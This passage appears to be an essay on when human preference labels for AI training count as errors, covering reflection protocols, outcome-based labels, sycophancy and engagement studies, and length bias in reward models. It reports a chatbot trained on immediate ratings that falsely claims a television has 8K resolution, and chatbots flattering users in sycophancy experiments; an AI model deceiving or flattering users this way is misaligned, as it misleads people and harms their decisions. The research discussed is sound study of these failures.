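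*Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked annotators in interviews whether, after analyzing some texts in more detail, they would have liked to change their rankings of how fair the texts were. When an annotator's answer and explanation seemed to conflict, the interviewers also asked whether the annotator would now approach the case differently. These questions could uncover mistakes that repeating the original task would miss. But they also suggest to annotators that something needs correcting, so a "yes" is weaker evidence than a fresh choice.

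Any study of this kind has to allow for labels that would have changed anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about a third of preferences changed within three days without anyone learning anything new. The researchers left slight preferences out of their later tests because people repeated them so unreliably. So if a third of labels changed after a fact-check, the facts might have had no effect. Annotators who change their labels after a discussion may only be giving way to a more persuasive colleague.

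### A protocol for one pair

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Answer A has 250 words and five steps, and the fourth step is to apply chlorine bleach, which damages wool. Answer B has 70 words and recommends blotting the stain and then using cool water and a mild detergent. An annotator prefers A. To find out whether that label is an error by the annotator's own standards, we could proceed as follows:

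1. Before the annotator chooses, fix the question: "Which answer would you rather receive if this were your rug?" Allow "no preference" as an answer. Have the annotator write down what they want from an answer, then choose and give a reason.
2. Have someone who doesn't know what the annotator chose prepare a short list of checked facts about both answers. The list should include what bleach does to wool, but no recommendation.
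3. A week later, show the pair again in the opposite order, without the earlier choice. Randomly give half of the annotators who chose A the list of facts, and give the other half a list of true but irrelevant facts, such as the number of sentences in each answer. Make sure that everyone has time to read both answers to the end.
4. After the second choice, show each annotator both of their choices and their original reasons. Let them endorse either choice, revise what they said they wanted, or leave the conflict alone.
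5. Repeat the comparison after another week, again without showing the earlier choices, to see whether the result lasts.

The irrelevant facts serve the same purpose as Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules. If 45 of 100 annotators switch to B after learning about the bleach, and 15 of 100 switch after reading the irrelevant facts, the information about bleach accounts for about 30 percentage points of the switching. The other 15 switches in the first group probably come from random variation or from being asked again. We can't tell from the comparison which annotators made those 15 switches, so we have to look at what each annotator wanted and why they switched.

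| What the annotator does | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wanted to save the rug, learns about the bleach, and switches to B | Corrected error |
| Meant to choose B the first time but clicked A | Corrected error |
| Learns nothing relevant, and finds B more appealing this week | Change of mind |
| Learns that most other annotators chose B, and switches | Change of mind |
| Learns about the bleach, but switches only because B now seems friendlier | Change of mind |
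| Learns about the bleach and keeps A, planning to skip that step | No error |
| Decides after reading both answers that brevity matters more than they had thought | Depends on whether reflection may change what the annotator wants |

A reversal counts as a corrected error if the annotator had a false belief about the answers or made a slip, and correcting it leads them to B by the standard they had already stated. We need that standard in writing from the first step, since people can easily find a reason for a new choice afterwards. The last step of the protocol is to check whether the reversal lasts, because an annotator who returns to A a week later, still knowing about the bleach, may not have been correcting an error when they switched to B.

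The annotator who comes to value brevity is harder to classify. Brandt would allow reflection to change what people want if facts and logic caused the change. If they did here, the first label was wrong on his account. But this annotator had no false belief about either answer when they chose A, and A best fitted what they wanted at the time. Calling that choice an error means judging it by a standard they adopted later. An annotator might be happy to do that, but a developer who does it for them is doing more than correcting mistakes.

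## Can downstream outcomes define the true label?

Chlorine bleach damages wool, so advice to use it on a wool rug is bad even if readers like the advice. This suggests defining the true label as the answer that leaves the user better off by some stated measure. Under this definition, if more rugs survive when their owners read answer B than when they read answer A, then B is the true label. Everyone who chose A was wrong, including annotators who would choose it again after careful reflection.

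This standard can provide a labeling function in the usual sense, because the true label no longer depends on who compared the answers. But nobody can observe both results for the same person, since someone who read B and saved the rug can't also have read A that evening. Researchers can only assign the two answers to different people at random and compare the groups' average results, so the resulting label applies to a group of users.

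### Choosing the measure, the horizon, the users and the comparison

A student asks a chatbot for help with an algebra problem. One answer gives the full solution and the other gives only a hint. Here are some invented average marks for students who receive each answer:

| Students | Mark | Full solution | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | Homework tonight | 80 | 50 |
| Struggling | Test next week | 55 | 50 |
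| Others | Homework tonight | 95 | 85 |
| Others | Test next week | 75 | 85 |

The full solution is better than the hint for everyone's homework, but on the test it is better only for struggling students. The hint gives a higher average test mark if half of the chatbot's users are struggling (67.5 against 65), while the full solution gives a higher one if 80% are (59 against 57). The true label therefore depends on the outcome, the time horizon and the mix of users.

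Homework and test results sometimes conflict. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved students' performance on mathematics practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without help.

We also have to decide what to hold equal when comparing two answers, including response time. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times on a French government site for comparing chatbots, points out that votes may not reflect all the drawbacks of a slow answer, such as follow-up questions that users never ask because they have waited too long.

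### Programmers and shoppers

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether people prefer the help that works best. In it, 243 programmers had 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks, either alone, with a chatbot, or with an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed. The models are now very old, but the comparison is still useful.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat messages with code copied |
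|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |

The changes are relative to programmers without AI, who averaged 400 seconds per task. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. That is hard to establish in general from so few models, and GPT-3.5 came first on all three measures. Chance could also explain why programmers accepted fewer suggestions from CodeLlama-34b than from the smaller CodeLlama-7b (p = 0.19). The comparison between CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 supports the conclusion more convincingly, because programmers accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often, although the two models saved similar amounts of time.

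Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion to read it properly, then delete it, so Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings better than the acceptance rates do. Approval was therefore a better guide to results when measured even a minute later, at least for tasks that took about six minutes.

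*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains how immediate approval can go wrong. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice must predict whether the product will suit them, and the advice influences that prediction. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, a shopper who needs 8K will expect to be happy with it and rate the advice highly, so training on such ratings rewards the false claim.

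The proposed remedy is to collect feedback after showing the evaluator simulated consequences. One language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and the simulation then shows whether the product meets the customer's requirement. The feedback is a form of informed reflection, but the information concerns what happened after the advice. A persuasive description can still affect which television the customer buys, but it doesn't change that television's resolution.

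The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, then had 200 people shop with one or the other. Each person had a requirement to meet, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
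| "True utility" (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a purchase that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scores 0.8.

A language model supplied the feedback for training both chatbots, so the experiment doesn't measure how badly human annotators' labels would have misled the first chatbot. But it shows that real shoppers can be about equally satisfied with good and bad advice until they learn what they bought. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not detectably among those who used the first chatbot, which misled people.

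### Flattery and companionship

Advice about personal conflicts is harder to score than a television. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, people read about a dispute and imagined being involved in it. In the second, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People rated sycophantic answers, which affirmed what they had done, about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not. But the sycophantic answers reduced their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

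Whether this left them worse off depends on who was at fault. The researchers chose imagined disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. They deliberately asked about real conflicts that were ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later reconciled.

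In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants assigned to a sycophantic chatbot later reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, an exploratory measure in the study.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", for example by having it express emotions and show interest in the user. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided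 relationships, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. After a month, there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health.

A developer who collected labels after the first conversation would therefore have overestimated how much people would like these chatbots later. But the researchers also asked how helpful the chatbot was, and people did not rate the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful at any stage. The gap between approval and outcomes therefore depended partly on which kind of approval the researchers asked about.

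Long-term satisfaction isn't a neutral measure either, because using a chatbot can change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the share of participants who preferred to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over a month of daily use. Judging the chatbot by how well it satisfied users' preferences at the end of the month would give it credit for satisfying a preference it had helped create.

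### Trials of learning

Education offers outcomes that are easier to measure, and approval often agrees with them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI learning aids improved learning. Among the 2,019 students who answered a survey, those who thought the aids had improved their educational experience outnumbered those who thought the aids had worsened it by 16 to 1. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of Google's LearnLM in British classrooms, supervising tutors approved the vast majority of the AI's messages, and students who received AI-supported tutoring learned more. The advantage appeared only on new problems, so a test on familiar material would have missed it.

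Both trials are evidence that people can tell when AI tutoring is useful. Labeling preferences is harder because people have to tell which of two forms of help is more useful.

Northcutt and colleagues' StudentBench comes closer to testing this. Students took a practice test for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, then had an hour of tutoring from one of 13 AI tutors or a human, and took a second test. Across 2,383 students, AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than watching unrelated videos. AI tutoring was statistically equivalent to human tutoring, with a difference of 0.6 points. Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans written by the AI tutors.

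The experts had clear preferences and particularly liked Anthropic's Opus models, but some AI tutors they ranked low taught as well as humans did. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed is part of the reason. Typical reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds, and in mathematics sessions faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more correct practice and larger gains. Experts can't see reply speed when they read a lesson plan. They may still have judged the plans correctly, since a plan is only one part of an hour's tutoring. They also tended to prefer practice problems from the tutors whose mathematics answers students disputed least.

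A developer can also build labels directly from predicted outcomes. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored possible replies from a mathematics tutor with this formula:

score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is the predicted probability that the student's next response will be correct, r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on the outcome. One reply counts as better than another if its score is more than 0.1 higher.

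In one of their examples, a student is calculating the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen. One reply works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total. The other asks only what $50 divided by 2 is. Both receive full marks for teaching, but the student's predicted chance of responding correctly is 59% after the first and 84% after the second. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 0.795 and 0.92, so the second reply is preferred. With λ at 0.25, the difference falls to about 0.06 and the pair gets no label.

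The second reply may well be better teaching, since the student was struggling with half dozens. But a tutor can always make the next response more likely to be correct by asking an easier question. The researchers included the teaching score to discourage this, so they evidently don't think the next response is all that matters. They also used a model of students rather than real ones. When two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to get a correct response, their rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). Asking annotators to predict outcomes therefore may not bring their labels much closer to the actual outcomes.

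### When people choose what they don't value

Companies can't follow up on most conversations, but they can easily observe how long people stay and whether they return. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) why such engagement data can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

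In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The user views a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, the considered self remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self insists on another item with probability p, whether or not the considered self has had enough. An item is worth v on average while the considered self is interested and nothing afterwards. The time it takes could have been spent on something worth W. If the user visits the platform at all, then on average:

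items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the period when the considered self is interested, and the second covers the time when only the impulsive self keeps the user there. If v is 2 and W is 1, we get:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
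| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |

If a company changed its content and sessions grew from five items to nine, it couldn't tell from session length whether the change had produced the second row or the third. Making the content still harder to stop would keep lengthening sessions until p reached 0.83, where the net benefit is zero. Beyond that point, the considered self would stay away, and the company would see its most engaged users suddenly quit.

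People may seek out chatbots both when they benefit and when they don't. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots increased people's desire for AI companionship, even as the chatbots became less engaging and brought no measurable health benefit. In StudentBench's mathematics sessions, by contrast, more messages were associated with more learning. A developer who treated longer conversations as a sign of better answers would reward both kinds of use.

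In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues count only the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. This assumption seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but some people may reasonably value an impulsive evening. The model also describes a user deciding whether to continue, while an annotator compares two answers. It applies most directly to clicks, return visits and quick votes, which may record the impulsive self's choice.

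### The outcome of an answer and the outcome of a label

The outcomes discussed so far are an answer's effects on its reader. A preference label also has effects, because developers use it to train a model. The label that produces the best model may not be the one that identifies the better answer.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) illustrates this with two recordings of a car. In one, the car takes a short route along the edge of a cliff and arrives safely, and in the other it takes a longer route far from the edge. The first drive had the better result, but a car trained to prefer that route may steer less precisely than the one in the recording and could go over the edge.

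Suppose the short route saves 10 minutes and we consider going over the cliff as bad as losing a million minutes. The short route is better only if the trained car's extra risk of falling is below 1 in 100,000. An annotator who watches the same two recordings should choose the short route for a car that meets this standard and the longer route for one that doesn't. A correct label can therefore become wrong if a company later improves its cars.

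Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliff squares. They generated labels under different assumptions about how often the trained agent would move at random. When the agent never moved at random, labels based on that assumption gave the best result, an average score of 7.92. When it moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 with labels based on the true rate and −8.45 with labels based on no random moves. But when 10% of its moves were random, it scored higher with labels based on no random moves (3.11) than with labels based on the true rate (1.47).

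People's beliefs about the agent affect their labels. The researchers showed some participants a video of a car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, then asked both groups to compare the same kinds of recorded drives. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. The groups had seen different evidence about the car, so they could disagree without being careless or having different values.

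Similarly, a chatbot might give two answers that both state the correct dose of a drug, one with complete confidence and the other with advice to check the package. A reader of the first answer does fine. But training on a label that ranks it higher might teach the chatbot to state doses confidently when it is wrong, so the second answer could be the better choice for training.

If downstream outcomes define the true label, it depends on the model, the training method and all the other labels. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal as the best agent that could be trained on any set of labels for the available pairs. If two sets produce equally good agents, a pair may have opposite labels in the two sets without either label being an error. An annotator who tried to meet this standard might also have to report that the worse of two answers is better. That label could be useful to the developer,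 but it would no longer record what the annotator preferred.

### Objections to outcomes as the standard

Someone has to decide how good or bad each outcome is. In the shopping experiment, an ideal purchase counted as +1 and an unsuitable one as −1. Suppose one chatbot leads 60 of 100 shoppers to an ideal purchase and 40 to an unsuitable one, while a more cautious chatbot leads 30 to an ideal purchase and the rest to buy nothing, which scores 0. The cautious chatbot has the higher average score, 0.30 to 0.20. If an unsuitable purchase counts as only −0.5, perhaps because shoppers can return it, the other chatbot scores higher, 0.40 to 0.30. We couldn't determine which penalty is right by collecting more data on what people bought.

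Many answers also have no measurable outcome. A poem might move one reader and bore another, and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" leaves nobody noticeably better off than "Hello!" would. Counting enjoyment as the outcome would mean asking people which poem they enjoyed more, which brings us back to preference labels. It seems better to accept that such pairs have no true label by this standard.

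Even when two answers lead to different outcomes, the difference may be too small to detect. If one answer solves the problem for 50% of users and another for 51%, a trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 39,000 users for each answer. A developer with hundreds of thousands of pairs can't run a trial for each one, so most labels would have to come from predictions by people or models. Those predictions could be wrong in the same ways as ordinary preferences.

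A convenient measure can also mislead. The student's next response, the rating after a first conversation and that night's homework are all easier to collect than what the developer presumably cares about. Longer studies help, but Northcutt and colleagues note that AI tutors can become outdated before such a study is finished. StudentBench did not test whether students remembered anything months later.

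The best reply to these objections is that people often agree about outcomes even when they disagree about style. Nearly everyone who asks about a wine stain wants a clean, undamaged rug, whether they prefer an answer of 70 words or 250. Ratings mix preferences about outcomes with preferences about style. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a standard increase in an answer's length was associated with 5.6 more rating points, and the same increase in its relevance to the question with 3.7. A trial could count damaged rugs instead of asking their owners to rate the writing. It could even settle some disputes about style, for example by showing that people who receive the longer answer skip the warning about bleach.

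This reply works well when one answer is better on every outcome people care about. It is weaker when outcomes conflict. Suppose the longer answer saves 96 rugs in 100 and the shorter one saves 95, but the longer answer takes two more minutes to read. A hundred readers would then spend an extra 200 minutes to save one rug. Some would think that worthwhile and others wouldn't, even if they all accepted the trial's results.

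## When is it a value judgment to call a preference for long answers an error?

Annotators could have at least four reasons for choosing the longer answer, and only one of them looks much like a mistake. Yet researchers usually call this preference "length bias", which suggests that it is a mistake, and look for ways to remove it.

### Four explanations of a length preference

An annotator may choose the longer answer because it contains more of what the user needs, or because the annotator likes detail. A hurried annotator may treat length as a sign of quality and choose without reading to the end. Annotators may also not care about length at all, if the longer answers in the dataset happened to be better in other ways.

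*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used test data from HH-RLHF in which annotators had preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The choice of pairs could produce that figure even if length had no effect on annotators' preferences. Suppose a strong chatbot wrote one answer in each pair and a weak one wrote the other, and the strong chatbot's answer was longer 77% of the time. If annotators chose the strong chatbot's answer 65% of the time, whatever its length, they would choose the longer answer in 0.77 × 0.65 + 0.23 × 0.35, or 58%, of pairs.

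A different experiment would test each explanation:

| If annotators choose longer answers because of | Then the preference should |
|---|---|
| Extra content | Survive when we pad the shorter answer to the same length without adding anything useful |
| A shortcut | Shrink when annotators have to read both answers and answer questions about them first |
| A liking for detail | Persist in the same people on new topics, after they have read both answers in full |
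| The choice of pairs | Disappear when longer answers are no more likely than shorter ones to come from the better chatbot |

Several explanations can be true of the same person. In one of the studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people tried chatbots on health questions. When a chatbot wrote long answers, they tended to scan for the relevant parts and didn't always notice its clarifying questions. But when the researchers raised the subject of length, participants tended to say they valued the longer answers. People can scan without being careless, since they also scan encyclopedias and still want them to be complete.

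Even a real shortcut doesn't make every label wrong. Suppose an annotator always picks the longer answer without reading, but would have picked the same answer in 70% of pairs after reading carefully. By the annotator's own standard, the other 30% of the labels are errors.

### Padding, expansion and truncation

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from content by proposing that an answer's perceived quality is the sum of two parts. *Desirability* doesn't depend on length and covers things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question, so repeating a paragraph adds nothing.

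The researchers had GPT-4 write answers under various instructions and then compare them with its ordinary answers. A win rate of 50% meant no preference. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length but lowered its win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details had an even lower win rate. When they varied the amount of information but not desirability, GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones.

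This is good evidence that GPT-4 was rewarding content more than length. It is weaker evidence about mild wordiness, because an answer that repeats itself three times looks like a malfunction. It also doesn't show why human annotators choose longer answers.

Hu and colleagues found that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They then built a benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, describing length as an extraneous factor that shouldn't confound the assessment of content. Like length-controlled AlpacaEval, the benchmark removes a longer answer's advantage even when that answer wins by telling the user more.

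*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this more directly on five AI judges, all since replaced by newer models. In 50 "expansion" pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. In 25 "truncation" pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after roughly 40% of the text. The expansion score below is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

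| Judge | Expansion score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

On the truncation pairs, every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Soumik concludes that the two Gemini models and Llama favor length regardless of content, while Claude and GPT-4o are more sensitive to quality. The Gemini models and Llama do seem to favor longer answers even when they contain no new facts. The evidence that Claude prefers concise answers is weak, since −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs.

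The test also relies on Soumik's decision to count a tie as correct for every expansion pair, which made any preference a bias by definition. But the expansions added "detail and elaboration", and a beginner might learn more from a fact with an explanation than from the fact alone.

Soumik used human preferences to check whether judges' preference for formatting should count as a bias. Two annotators preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while four of the five judges preferred them 73% to 97% of the time. Those judges were therefore biased relative to human preference, but we can't use that standard to decide whether people are biased toward long answers.

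### The normative target of Fein and colleagues

Math problems offer a firmer standard. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school questions. For each question, they had a small language model write a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words), and a more verbose version of the correct one (477 words). They checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

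| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than a coin toss when the solutions were about equally long. It did well on the verbose solutions only because the correct one was longer. The four newer models had the opposite problem. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have gone too far. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a wrong solution to a verbose correct one 44% of the time. (The small model that wrote the verbose versions may have introduced some mistakes, which would be a good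 reason to mark them down.)

To correct the reward models, the researchers averaged each model's internal activations over verbose solutions and over concise ones. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and removed the part of each answer's representation that lay along it. This brought DeBERTa back to roughly chance and recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models.

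Fein and colleagues are unusually explicit about their standard. Their "normative target" is "the absence of length-driven reward differences when answer correctness is held fixed". They add that verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer.

These are two different requirements. Suppose a reward model gives a concise correct solution 5 points, a verbose correct solution 4, and an incorrect solution 0. It will never prefer a wrong answer because of length, so it meets the second requirement and would pass the test in the table. But it fails the first, because the two correct solutions have different scores. Almost everyone would accept the second requirement for math homework. The first is much more debatable, because a parent checking homework may want 171 words and a child who is stuck may want 477.

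Fein and colleagues say they are not aiming for "global length neutrality", in which scores have no overall correlation with length. On a broad benchmark, their correction reduced DeBERTa's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but it raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. Someone who wanted a correlation of zero would say the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B more biased, but by the standard of Fein and colleagues it became less biased, because it rejected fewer correct solutions for being long.

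Their standard depends on knowing which answer is correct. They acknowledge that the tradeoff between length and correctness is harder to measure for open-ended questions, which make up a large part of preference data.

### Bias as departure from a norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a general account of bias that fits how these researchers use the word. In *Bias* (2022), he says that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard set by a fair coin, and a biased referee departs from the norm of treating both teams alike.

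Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* explains that Kelly separates a neutral sense of "biased", which can apply to a coin, from a critical one. To criticize people as biased, we have to say that they departed from a *genuine* norm, one they ought to follow. Kishore (2024), in another review titled *Bias*, notes that a merely conventional or statistical norm isn't enough. If annotators choose the longer answer 65% of the time, they are biased in the neutral sense, relative to a rate of 50%. It takes a further argument to show that they ought to have chosen it 50% of the time.

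Much of the disagreement is about which differences are relevant. A basketball team can treat like cases alike and still hire good players more often than bad ones, because skill is a relevant difference. Similarly, an annotator who favors longer answers treats like cases alike if the additional detail is a relevant difference, but not otherwise. This is why an accusation of bias so often provokes a counter-accusation. A developer who likes short answers can call the annotators biased toward length, and they can reply that the developer is biased toward brevity.

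Kelly's account also fits the possibility that the preference for long answers came from the choice of pairs. According to Public Discourse (2023), which discusses the book, an unbiased process can have a biased outcome. Even if annotators ignore length, a reward model can learn from their dataset to favor long answers.

The main objection to the account is that some systematic departures from a norm don't seem to be biases. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and applies it wrongly to both teams, which makes the referee incompetent but not biased. An annotator who always overlooks mistakes in the last paragraph might be similar. The objection seems right about the ordinary meaning of "bias", but we still need a norm, in this case the rules of basketball, to call the referee incompetent.

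### Which norms define an error?

Psychologists have long argued about where such norms come from. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read a description of Linda that made her sound like a feminist, then said whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second. Kahneman and Tversky called this a fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

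In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objects that Kahneman and Tversky chose a rule of probability before looking at the content of the question. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible. In some studies, 20% to 50% of people also seem to have read "Linda is a bank teller" as implying that she is not a feminist. These people broke no rule, because they were answering a different question. When experimenters asked about frequencies instead of a single probability, the share of people making the supposed mistake of ranking "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller" fell from about 85% to 20% or less.

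Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, reply that their standards were varied and often objective, as when they compared people's estimates with measured quantities. They add that a common way to show that a factor affects judgment is to vary it while holding the objective criterion constant. For example, a mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, although its distance hasn't changed.

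Fein and colleagues used this method when they varied a solution's length while holding its correctness constant. It works well for mountains and math problems because we can measure distance and check arithmetic. For open-ended answers, we need something else to hold constant, and we can't use "quality" if people disagree about whether detail is part of it.

According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, Gigerenzer objects that researchers dogmatically assumed norms for such judgments, but he doesn't deny that appropriate norms exist. Gigerenzer (2001) says that psychologists rarely construct a norm for the problem at hand, and Gigerenzer (2018) says that behavioral economists interpreted departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the mind instead of flaws in the theory.

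The same criticism applies to some work on length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between a reward model's scores and the length of answers. They say this contradicts human intent, because length alone shouldn't determine how helpful an answer is. But scores can correlate with length without being determined by length alone. They also say that annotators can be expected to favor longer sentences, yet in their causal diagram they treat length as a confounder separate from true human preferences, which assumes that the annotators' preference for length isn't part of what they want.

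Zhao and colleagues make a similar assumption in their method. They train a second model to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, then train the reward model to be uncorrelated with those predictions. With one version of the reward model, agreement with annotators fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the annotator had chosen the longer answer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on the others. They describe the fall as evidence that the model had discarded a shortcut. In their limitations section, however, they say it is an open question whether human preferences are entirely independent of length. People often want thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them.

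Their results give some support to this doubt. Before the correction, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and in some cases fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues interpret the whole curve as bias. But we would expect much the same curve if very short answers tended to leave things out and extra length stopped helping after about 100 tokens.

### A finding and a choice

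Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of equally accurate answers and choose the longer one in 650. The table shows what we could report under different norms.

| Stated norm | Departure from it |
|---|---|
| Choose the shorter answer | 650 labels |
| Choose the longer answer | 350 labels |
| Choose what you would choose after reading both answers in full | Unknown until annotators do so |
| Length should make no difference on average | 15 percentage points, but no particular label |

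Each entry in the second column is a finding or could become one. People who disagree about which norm to adopt should still agree that 650 labels depart from the first norm, and if we had miscounted, somebody could correct us. But these results can't settle their disagreement about which norm to adopt, and neither could more labels.

Most "length bias" research assumes the norm in the last row, which is about rates and doesn't identify any errors. Bringing the rate down to 50% would mean reversing 150 of the 650 choices, but the norm doesn't determine which 150. We can therefore know that a dataset has a length bias in this sense without knowing that any single label in it is wrong. To call a label an error, we need a norm that determines which answer in that pair should be preferred.

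Facts can still help us choose a norm if we already accept a more basic one. Someone who thinks answers should help students understand has a reason to care how length affects understanding. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. The study was observational, and tutors may write more for students who are already confused. If a randomized trial confirmed the effect, it would be a good reason to tell annotators to prefer shorter replies in tutoring data, but not in data meant for other purposes, such as bedtime stories.

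Calling a preference for long answers an error is a value judgment whenever people could reasonably reject the norm behind that claim. If everyone involved already accepts the norm, they can disagree only about the finding.

### Gold or silver?

Zhang and colleagues give an example from MultiPref in which annotators disagreed. The user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer has 356 words and lists factors to consider, beginning with style. The other has 53 words and says that the choice depends on the individual's preference. At a typical reading speed, the first takes about a minute and a half and the second about 13 seconds. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose the longer answer.

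A developer's instructions could determine which labels are errors. If the developer asks annotators to prefer concise answers to simple questions, 60 labels are errors. If the developer asks them to prefer the answer that does more to help the user decide, the longer answer probably wins and 40 labels are errors. Under the InstructGPT rule for borderline cases, annotators choose the answer they would rather receive, so there might be no errors. The number of errors therefore depends on the instructions, which express the developer's decision about what the chatbot should be like.

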